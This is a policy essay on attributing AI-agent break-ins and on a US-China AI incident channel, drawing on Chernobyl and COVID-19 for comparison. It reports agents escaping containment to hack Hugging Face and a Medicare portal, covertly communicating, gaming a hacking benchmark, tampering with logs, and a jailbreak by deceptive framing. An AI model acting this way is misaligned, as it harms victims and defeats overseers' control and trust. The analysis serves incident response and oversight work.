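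The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl. Automatic stations in Sweden recorded the radiation on Sunday, but nobody noticed the readings until Monday, when workers at a nuclear plant near Stockholm also found high levels. Radio Moscow announced the accident at nine that evening, about eight hours after the Swedish discovery, according to Marples (1986) in *Chernobyl and Nuclear Power in the USSR*. By then nearly 68 hours had passed since the explosion. One Kiev newspaper put the announcement at the bottom of page three, below an article about two pensioners who wanted a telephone. Tens of thousands of people in Kiev joined the usual May Day parade.

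Soviet journalists responded to the Chernobyl disaster in two different ways on 29 April. A commentator on Radio Moscow blamed Three Mile Island on its owners' "criminal neglect". That evening a colleague said that the major breakdowns there and at Chernobyl called for more international cooperation. The accusations continued for a while. On 5 May Izvestia ran a long article about accidents at nuclear plants in the United States and Britain that did not mention Chernobyl.

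Western accounts were also unreliable. One news agency reported around 2,000 casualties. Moscow said two people had died, which Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, called "frankly preposterous". He had good reason to distrust the Soviet government, but its figure was probably correct at the time. It was misleading because many firefighters and plant workers had already received fatal doses of radiation. At least 31 people had died by September.

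### Was it true that it couldn't happen here?

Some Western commentators blamed the Soviet system for the Chernobyl accident. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* called Soviet society "far too primitive" for nuclear power. In *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership* (1986), an interview with the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev, the interviewer summed up the Western reaction as the idea that everything was "entirely different over there".

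The best technical argument that American reactors were different was that the standard design could not run away as the RBMK had at Chernobyl, because losing water would slow its chain reaction. This difference is relevant because it would have prevented the accident.

American officials more often mentioned containment, a reasonable but weaker argument. Larry Speakes, the White House spokesman, said that such an accident could not happen in the United States because its power reactors had containment structures and other safeguards. Containment had worked at Three Mile Island. But five American reactors that made material for nuclear weapons had no containment structures. One of them, at Hanford, used graphite and also supplied steam for electricity. The Energy Department said that these reactors ran at lower temperatures and had filters. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at an environmental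 group, replied that the Soviets had said similar things about theirs. The department shut the Hanford reactor for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it.

American operators were better trained than Chernobyl's in 1986, partly because the United States had already had an accident of its own in 1979. Soviet officials said that Chernobyl's operators had had little chance to practise on simulators. American officials pointed out that their own operators had also spent little time on them before 1979, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*.

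So Americans were largely right that this accident could not happen at their power plants, but other serious accidents were still possible. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at Fukushima in Japan. Three reactors of American design melted down, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped even though all three had containment.

However, a coalition of 18 groups in the United States, including the Sierra Club and Greenpeace, said that Americans risked a similar accident as long as they had nuclear plants. The coalition had already wanted to phase out nuclear power, just as Walske's members had wanted to keep it. People can have self-serving reasons for treating an accident as a common warning, as well as for treating it as a foreign failure.

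### From accusation to agreement

On 5 May 1986, G7 leaders meeting in Tokyo called for a treaty that would require governments to report nuclear accidents. Gorbachev did not speak publicly about Chernobyl until 14 May, when he accused Western governments and media of lying about the accident but also proposed an international early warning system.

In August 1986, Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign specialists at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. Their leader, the chemist Valery Legasov, said that operators in a hurry had deliberately violated procedures. He also blamed complacency, since Chernobyl had the best reliability record of the country's 15 reactors of that type. The delegation disclosed that the staff had tried similar tests in 1982 and 1984, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl special report* (1986).

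The Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident was remarkably frank by Soviet standards, but it put too much of the blame on the operators. A group of advisers to the IAEA (1992) revised it, putting more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to pass on experience between Soviet plants. Engineers had noticed the problem with the control rods in 1983, during tests on an RBMK in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl.

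Governments adopted two treaties on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the explosion:

- The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to tell the IAEA and countries that may be affected at once if an accident could send a dangerous amount of radioactive material across a border. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident.
- The Convention on Assistance sets out how a state can ask for help after a nuclear accident and how others should provide it. It does not force a state to ask.

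Diplomats could work so quickly partly because the IAEA had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island. Both superpowers signed the treaties on the first day. As a compromise over military secrets, states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The state where an accident happens is also the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. Some governments would still rather deny an accident, as the unclaimed ruthenium cloud of 2017 suggests.

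American and Soviet specialists also began to visit each other. In early 1987 Fred Bernthal of the NRC and nine colleagues spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. He said the Soviets were "going through much the same thing" as Americans after Three Mile Island, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*. That autumn 13 Soviet specialists toured American plants, including Three Mile Island. Their leader said they had to bring their methods for calculating accident risk up to the American level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visitors Say Their Own Standards Must Be Improved*. In April 1988 the two governments signed an agreement to work together on reactor safety.

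In May 1989 the companies and state bodies that ran nuclear plants met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members inspect each other's plants and share reports of mishaps. The inspections are a practical remedy for distancing, because engineers who have spent a week in a foreign control room find it harder to believe that everything there is different from their own plant.

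American and Soviet experts had already exchanged information on reactor safety during the Cold War, until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, according to the NRC's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*. The exchanges resumed after Gorbachev met President Reagan in 1985, only months before Chernobyl, so some of the cooperation that followed the disaster might have happened without it.

### COVID-19

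The United States and China were more polite to each other at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic than the superpowers were just after Chernobyl. On 24 January 2020 President Trump thanked China for its "efforts and transparency". Seven weeks later Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan, the city where doctors had first identified the disease. Within days Trump was calling the virus the "Chinese virus". On 30 April he said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, but he did not publish the evidence. Chinese officials later demanded an investigation of Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory in Maryland.

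China's record on disclosure was mixed. Officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January. But the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues, and the authorities did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

Nobody has established where the COVID-19 virus came from. It may have passed from animals to people, possibly at a market in Wuhan near where many early patients lived or worked. Or it may have escaped during research, since a laboratory in the city studied related viruses. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared important records. In January 2025 the CIA had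 said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin but agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon.

The quarrel damaged cooperation on the pandemic. In March 2020 the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on the phrase "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took more than three months to endorse a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the WHO. In July 2020 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, which he accused of deferring to China.

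Public opinion worsened too. The Pew Research Center found in the summer of 2020 that 78 per cent of Americans put a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the virus's global spread on China's initial handling of it. Over the same period its surveys showed a growing dislike of China:

| Date of survey | Americans with an unfavourable view of China |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | 47% |
| 2019 | 60% |
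| March 2020 | 66% |
| Summer 2020 | 73% |

The pandemic can't explain all of this. The figure rose by 13 points between 2018 and 2019, during a trade war and before the pandemic began, and by another 13 points by the summer of 2020. Chinese opinion of the United States also worsened. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that Chinese respondents' rating of the country fell by about a point on a ten-point scale between 2019 and May 2020.

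### Why did the cases turn out differently?

| | Three Mile Island, read in Moscow | Chernobyl, read in Washington | COVID-19, in Washington and Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of disclosure | The same day, though the company played it down | Nearly three days, and only after Sweden detected it | Quick about the first cases, slower about how the virus spread |
| Clarity of the cause | Broadly clear within months | Broadly clear within four months | Still unknown |
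| Technical contacts | Active until the end of 1979 | Newly restored, with the IAEA as a meeting place | Shrinking |
| Leaders' interests | Moscow wanted to expand nuclear power | Both governments wanted to save nuclear power, and both were exploring better relations | Each government faced criticism at home and gained from blaming the other |
| Outcome | Mostly distancing | Accusations, then cooperation | Thanks, then accusations |

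Quick disclosure seems to matter less than one might expect for whether rivals cooperate after a disaster. Moscow disclosed Chernobyl late and under pressure, yet the Soviet Union and the United States cooperated afterwards. China hid the extent of SARS for months in 2002 and 2003. It then dismissed its health minister, and American and Chinese health officials worked together more closely than before.

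A clear cause probably helps more. Once experts agreed that the reaction in an RBMK reactor could speed up as its water boiled, they had something to fix, whoever was to blame. They didn't need to settle every detail, and years later an article in Nuclear Engineering International still disputed the official finding that the slowing pumps had helped to start the power surge. With no agreed origin for COVID-19, each government could choose an explanation that suited it.

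Technical contacts let experts share information while politicians are still arguing. When Chernobyl exploded, the IAEA already had staff, draft rules and a place to meet. By contrast, Reuters reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in the three years before COVID-19. But contacts alone are not enough, since American and Soviet reactor experts were still in touch when the Soviet government dismissed the Three Mile Island accident.

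Leaders' interests fit the outcomes best, but it is easy to find a suitable interest in hindsight. If Gorbachev had responded to Chernobyl with more secrecy, historians would have pointed to his need to protect Soviet prestige.

Another explanation is that Chernobyl and SARS killed nobody in the United States, while COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. The accidents may also have mostly strengthened existing trends in relations, which were improving before Chernobyl and worsening before COVID-19. If so, a serious AI accident during a period of hostility would be more likely to deepen suspicion than to end it.

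Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right. If each of the four conditions in the table can be favourable or unfavourable, there are 16 possible combinations, and we have historical examples of only a few. Several conditions also changed together. For example, Gorbachev's interest in better relations helped to restore technical contacts, so nobody can tell from Chernobyl how well contacts would have worked without him. The cases suggest that contacts such as an AI incident channel are worth building before an accident, but they don't show that such a channel would succeed between governments that want to blame each other.

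Distancing may be even more tempting with AI, because real differences can disappear quickly. A Chinese official could blame an American agent's escape on greedy companies, as the Soviet press did with the American reactor accident in 1979, although Chinese companies also compete for customers and train their agents similarly. An American official could say that Chinese laboratories have fewer escapes only because their models are weaker. That may well be true, but it is a poor reason for Chinese developers to ignore American accidents. Although an American power reactor will never behave like an RBMK, a Chinese model may match today's best American one within months.

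## Can investigators tell an AI agent's own act from a state's attack?

An AI agent that escapes does its damage on other people's computers, where it steals passwords and copies files much as a spy would. For days or weeks, its victims may know only that someone has broken in. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, by contrast, nobody had to ask whose it was or whether someone had ordered the explosion.

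To explain such a break-in, investigators have to answer four questions:

1. Where did the attack come from?
2. Which AI model and tools carried it out?
3. Who was operating them?
4. Did anyone direct the harmful act?

Victims can usually begin to trace an attack, because their own records show which outside computers connected to theirs. The company that hosts the model can identify it more easily than the victim can, and may also have account and payment records that reveal the operator. A government deciding whether to retaliate cares most about whether anyone directed the act, which is what the victim is least able to determine. The best evidence is the instructions the agent received, and often only the operator has those.

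People often treat an answer to one of the four questions as an answer to all of them. Hackers commonly rent or hijack computers abroad, so an attack from a Chinese server may have been launched by someone outside China. Anyone can run a Chinese model, as hackers do with ARTEX. Even if the operator is Chinese, it may be a company whose agent has exceeded its instructions.

Suppose an official knows that an attack came from a Chinese server. To conclude that Beijing ordered it, he also has to believe that the people controlling the server were Chinese, that they worked for the state, and that the state told them to attack. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the one before, the chance that all three are true is

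0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so an official who is fairly confident at every step should be close to undecided about the conclusion.

### Five days without a culprit

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that investigators can identify an attack as the work of AI agents before they know who is responsible. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The company told the public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that got in through the systems that process uploaded data, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company was sure that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model they ran on or who was responsible. It reported the matter to law enforcement.

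From more than 17,000 logged events, Hugging Face staff worked out what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. They also traced the attack back one step, to an application that a customer of Modal Labs, another American company, had left unsecured. Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agent had accessed Modal's own systems, but Hugging Face then amended its account to say that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. Investigators who asked only where the attack came from could have blamed the wrong party.

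On the second question, Hugging Face considered whether someone had jailbroken a model on a company's servers or was running an open-weight model without restrictions. Both possibilities involve a person who wanted to hack. The main culprit turned out to be an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running internally, which fits neither. During those five days, an official who already thought Chinese open-weight models were the main danger could easily have settled on the open-weight explanation.

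OpenAI didn't know it was responsible either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Staff cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages the agents had been leaving each other, and fixed the flaw, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

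When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked the company whether OpenAI was among those affected. Three days later, OpenAI identified the break-in on its own systems. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

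The matching credentials answered the third question, but finding the match required both companies' records. The companies were also on good terms, whereas a Chinese laboratory that found an American company's passwords in its logs might not know whom to call, or might decide not to call. If the US government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI could honestly have said that it had no reason to think so.

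With help from the police and the hosting companies, Hugging Face might eventually have traced the traffic to OpenAI's network. That would have been suggestive but not conclusive, because hackers could have taken over OpenAI's machines, or an employee could have misused them.

Hugging Face's records contained some clues about whether anyone had directed the agents. Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on the company's fuller report, pointed out that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This is weak evidence of an accident, because a careful spy would also avoid breaking things. The agents' interest in material about ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, is a better clue, because an AI taking the test would have an obvious use for that material and few governments would.

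### What the later reports added

Better evidence on the fourth question came from two reports on 26 August. OpenAI said in its technical report that the prototype had been mainly responsible and that the security firm CrowdStrike had helped validate its key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI for a total of six days. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

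They found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been sharing an unauthorised message board. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, sometimes by tampering with logs.

This changed the explanation of what the agents were trying to do. In July, Hugging Face had said they were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and his co-authors concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Even after everyone knew who had run the agents, it took five more weeks and access to OpenAI's internal records to get a good explanation of what they were trying to do.

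The evidence convinces me that nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing story, outsiders examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and Hugging Face's independent record of the agents' behaviour fits OpenAI's explanation. But a hostile government could point out that OpenAI chose which period counted as part of the incident, and that the outsiders worked from records OpenAI held.

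### A breach that nobody noticed

In the Australian case, the victim did not investigate because it didn't know anything had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

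OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited until 10 September to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an email address meant for public tips. Staff there read the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

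Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning people, but now thought it better to warn them with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

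TechRadar points out that organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. Services Australia confirmed the flaw 88 days after the breach, so an agency with that policy would have had two days left to save its logs before OpenAI's account became its only source on what happened.

If Services Australia had caught the intruder in June, it could reasonably have suspected a foreign government. It would have seen someone try one health agency, move on to another and break in before dawn, looking for data that a spy might well want. The agency's own logs might not have shown that the intruder was working on a question about medical spending.

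### GTG-1002

The opposite happened in a 2025 case, where the company hosting the model saw the instructions but outsiders could not check who had sent them. In November of that year, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic called the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

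By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and built a system that ran Claude as an agent. They told Claude it was working for a genuine security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

The attackers used Claude on Anthropic's servers, so the company could see their instructions to it. Those instructions are very good evidence that people directed the attack, even though an AI carried out most of it. The evidence that those people worked for the Chinese state is much harder to judge. A hosting company may know where users log in from, how they pay, when they work and whether they reuse equipment from earlier attacks, but Anthropic did not say which of these clues, if any, it relied on to attribute the attack to China.

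Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could have checked against their own records. Some also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic wrote that Claude had sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a discovery, and it later corrected an exaggerated figure for the attack's speed. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it sells AI for cyber defence. Chinese officials denied involvement and said China opposes hacking.

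Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold its evidence, because attackers who learn how they were identified can avoid the same mistake next time. Chinese state hackers have done similar things before, so the attribution is plausible. But readers have to take it largely on trust, and Chinese readers have little reason to trust Anthropic.

| Question | Hugging Face, as known on 16 July | Hugging Face, after the August reports | GTG-1002, as published |
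| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where did it come from? | Public hosting services | OpenAI's internal systems, by way of those services | Accounts on Anthropic's service |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI prototype | Claude |
| Who operated it? | Unknown | OpenAI | A Chinese state group, on Anthropic's word |
| Did anyone direct the harm? | Apparently, a hacker | No, on good evidence | Yes, on good evidence |

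In both cases, AI agents carried out most of the attack, and the model was American. An investigator who knew only these two facts could not have told which attack was an accident.

### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published guidance on control incidents. It depends on the answer to the fourth question, because an action counts as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The attacks on Hugging Face and Medicare fit this definition, but GTG-1002 does not. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, particularly before release and with some safeguards off.

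Such an organisation knows what it told its agents to do, so it can at least begin to apply the definition. The victim can't, since it sees only what the agents did. Even the operator can have trouble ruling out an adversary. An agent may read thousands of web pages during a task, any of which could contain a hidden command. Someone could also have tampered with the model during training so that it misbehaves when it meets a particular signal.

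Suppose a command hidden in a web page makes an American company's agent break into a Chinese hospital. The model, the tools and the operator would all be American, but the break-in would be neither the agent's own act nor an American attack. The company would have to find the page to prove this.

Other cases are hard to classify even when investigators know all the facts. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests after being told that they were in an offline simulation. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic wanted the models to hack something, but not those organisations. It mainly blamed its own operational failures, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the models had departed from their instructions at all.

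Eurasia Review argues that an agent's fluent explanation of why it acted is no substitute for network records, tool logs and the accounts of the people affected. Investigators should also report what the agent did separately from their theories about what it intended. The logs need protection, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with some.

Running the agent again may not help much either. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Investigators could repeat the task 100 times without telling the agent to break out. If it broke out in 5 of those attempts, they would know that it can do so unprompted, but not whether someone had told it to on the day of the attack.

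Under the guidance, operators should keep the evidence investigators would need. The National Law Review lists the model, earlier versions saved during training, the test environment, and actions the agent attempted but a safeguard rejected. Operators should also keep time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter. People should verify the key facts, and operators should also check them with models from a different family, presumably because a related model might share the same faults.

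METR wants investigators to go further and ask whether particular training runs rewarded the bad behaviour, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. A government that thinks it is under attack may act before even these early inquiries are finished.

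### Same evidence, different conclusions

Until the investigation is finished, officials have to judge from incomplete evidence, and their conclusions will depend heavily on what they already believed. Suppose two officials consider only two explanations for a break-in, a state attack and a runaway agent. The first starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a state attack, and the second starts with even odds. Investigators then find evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the culprit is a runaway agent as if it is a state.

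By Bayes' rule, each official should multiply the starting odds of a state attack by one-fifth:

first official: 9/1 × 1/5 = 9/5, which is a 64% chance of a state attack

second official: 1/1 × 1/5 = 1/5, which is a 17% chance of a state attack

Both officials have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first still thinks a state probably did it, while the second thinks it was probably an accident. To bring the first official's estimate of a state attack below 50 per cent, the evidence would have to be more than nine times as likely under a runaway agent as under a state attack. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would reduce his estimate to 26 per cent. Two extracts from the same company's logs are not independent, though, because if someone has falsified one, the other is suspect too.

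No evidence can convince an official that a runaway agent was responsible if the official starts by giving that explanation zero probability. Hugging Face's first list of possible culprits left out a runaway agent, and the company corrected it within days because OpenAI came forward.

In 2024, odds of 9 to 1 against a runaway agent would have overstated the chance of one, because nobody had documented a serious case. By late 2026, according to Information Age, OpenAI alone had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A strange, highly automated break-in with no obvious purpose is now much more likely to be an accident than it was two years earlier. An official with an enemy image of the rival may still use the old odds.

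The right starting odds also depend on where the intrusion seems to come from. Chinese officials have read about many American agents that escaped by accident, so they have grounds to consider an accident when an intrusion comes from an American laboratory. American officials know of hardly any comparable Chinese cases and of many Chinese state hackers, so they could start with much higher odds of an attack without being biased. If Chinese laboratories have kept escapes quiet, their silence makes the next one look more like an attack.

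### When state hackers use agents too

Noisy behaviour used to be a fairly good sign that no skilled spy was involved, because experienced human hackers usually try to do as little as possible to avoid notice. The agents at Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. But state hackers now use agents too, and those agents can also be noisy. State hackers used them in GTG-1002, by Anthropic's account, and more recently through ARTEX.

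A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a runaway agent is noisy 90 per cent of the time and a human state hacker 18 per cent of the time. Noise is then five times as likely under a runaway agent, as in the example above. Now suppose that half of state attacks use agents that are as noisy as the runaway kind. The chance that a state attack is noisy becomes

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 18% = 54%

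and noise is only about 1.7 times as likely under a runaway agent.

| Share of state attacks that use agents | Chance of a state attack after noise, starting from 9 to 1 | Chance of a state attack after noise, starting from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 17% |
| Half | 84% | 38% |
| All | 90% | 50% |

If every state attacker used such agents, noise would tell investigators nothing, and both officials would end up where they started.

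Observers who expect a cunning enemy could also easily mistake a clumsy agent's failures for deliberate distractions. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned decoy activity, which suggests an attacker trying to mislead investigators. It later reported that most of the agents' actions had achieved nothing, though the two descriptions may not refer to the same actions.

Investigators may now learn more from what an intruder was looking for than from how it behaved, as was the case with the ExploitGym material at Hugging Face. But an agent's task can also make an accident look more like a state's attack. The Medicare agent was trying to answer a question about public spending, which led it to government health data that a foreign intelligence service might also want.

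## What could make a state believe a rival that says its AI acted on its own?

After a break-in by an AI agent, an innocent government and a guilty one would both say that nobody ordered it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, raised the problem with Channel 4 News in September 2026. If the next agent to escape were American and hacked a Chinese website, Washington would need some way to convince Beijing that the agent had acted on its own.

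If a Chinese power company were hacked, Washington might say that an American laboratory's agent had broken in while doing research. This could be true, since OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in much the same way. But it would also be a convenient excuse for American spies who had been caught. Or American officials could have asked an agent how long the power company could run without imported parts, knowing that it would probably have to hack the company to find out. They could then say truthfully that nobody had told it to hack anything. To judge the explanation, Beijing would have to see the task the agent was given as well as any orders to hack.

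### Why a denial proves little

Suppose Chinese investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that the break-in was an accident. An American denial should not change that estimate, because the United States would deny ordering the break-in whether or not it had done so. Kydd makes the same argument about announcements of good intentions.

A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is better evidence. Suppose that a government would send one after 60 per cent of accidents, but after only 5 per cent of its own spying operations. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an accident is then

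after an early warning: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

after no warning: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

The percentages are invented, but real spies do have little reason to alert a victim who suspects nothing. The less welcome second result is that once rivals expect early warnings, a government that sends none looks guiltier, even if it didn't know about the escape. OpenAI, for example, took almost two months to document the Medicare breach.

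Other steps can also make a notice more believable, if a spy would find them costly:

| What the sender does | Why a spy would avoid it | How it could still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a notice within hours | There is little time to invent a consistent story | An innocent company may not know what happened yet |
| Sends it before the victim notices | It ends an operation that was working | A spy who expects to be caught may confess first |
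| Shares the agent's task and logs | They could show who gave the orders | The sender chooses the logs and could forge some |
| Lets outsiders investigate | They may find the orders | The rival may not trust the outsiders |
| Helps with repairs | The spy loses the stolen passwords and the way in | The sender may keep a second way in |
| Pays for the damage and suspends similar agents | It costs money and time | A rich state may think the secrets are worth the price |

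Logs are more convincing if the sender could not have rewritten them. A company can put each day's logs through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing one word in the logs would produce a different string. If the company later shows the logs to Chinese investigators, they can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the string the company published before anyone knew about the break-in. This is one way to make the tamper-evident records Dong recommends, but it can't show that the logs were complete or accurate when the company first wrote them.

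A government that lies about one break-in also puts its later notices at risk. Let G be what it gains from a false excuse, d the chance that the rival discovers the lie, and V the value of having the rival believe its future notices. Lying pays if

G > d × V

V is small if a government expects to send one notice in ten years, and larger if it sends one every month. Frequent notices about minor escapes should therefore make a notice about a serious one more credible. They won't stop a government from lying if the secret is valuable enough.

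Governments could also make the excuse less useful. A 1972 treaty requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. If states had to pay for break-ins by their AI agents on the same terms, a state would save no money by saying that nobody ordered the break-in. The explanation would still matter to a victim deciding whether to retaliate.

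### What Washington and Beijing have announced

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, after meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

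When the two presidents met in Washington later that month, they agreed that their governments would set up a direct line for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites China's foreign ministry for this. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that the next round of talks was due on 27 November and was being prepared within the framework for trade talks.

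The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump said the same day that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition needn't stop the channel, since a duty to report accidents does not limit what anyone may build.

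| | Washington | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" | AI |
| Leader of the talks | Bessent | He Lifeng |
| Reason to send a notice | In September, a possible threat to national security; in November, a serious incident involving a country's own models | An "AI incident", with no public definition |
| Staff of the channel | Not announced by mid-November | Not announced by mid-November |
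| Duties after a notice | Not announced by mid-November | Not announced by mid-November |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes these gaps and cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. LaRoche thinks one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two agree on when to send a notice and how to respond to one.

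The phrase "its models" in Bessent's November wording is also ambiguous. If it covers every model that a country's companies have published, Beijing would have to notify Washington about hackers who run DeepSeek's models on their own computers, where neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can see them. If it covers only agents that a country's companies are running, it would apply to OpenAI's escapes but not to the Chinese models that Bessent complains about most.

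Some dangerous AI failures involve no escape. CNN reported on 18 September that a chatbot used by an American military analyst in the spring had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's finding. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang (2026) suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because the New York talks began two days after CNN's story. The timing is weak evidence, because the two countries had been discussing an AI dialogue since May and neither has linked the events. But the case is a good test of any definition, because it could have started a fight between the two countries even though no agent had broken into anything.

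Yuyuan Tantian, the state-affiliated account that attacked Anthropic in August, has been more specific than either government. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that doesn't comply. It argued that without these reports, nobody could collect cases and learn from them how the risk is changing.

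### Do the governments know enough to send a notice?

Even a government that wanted to use the channel might have nothing to send. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin object that AI companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information the channel would need.

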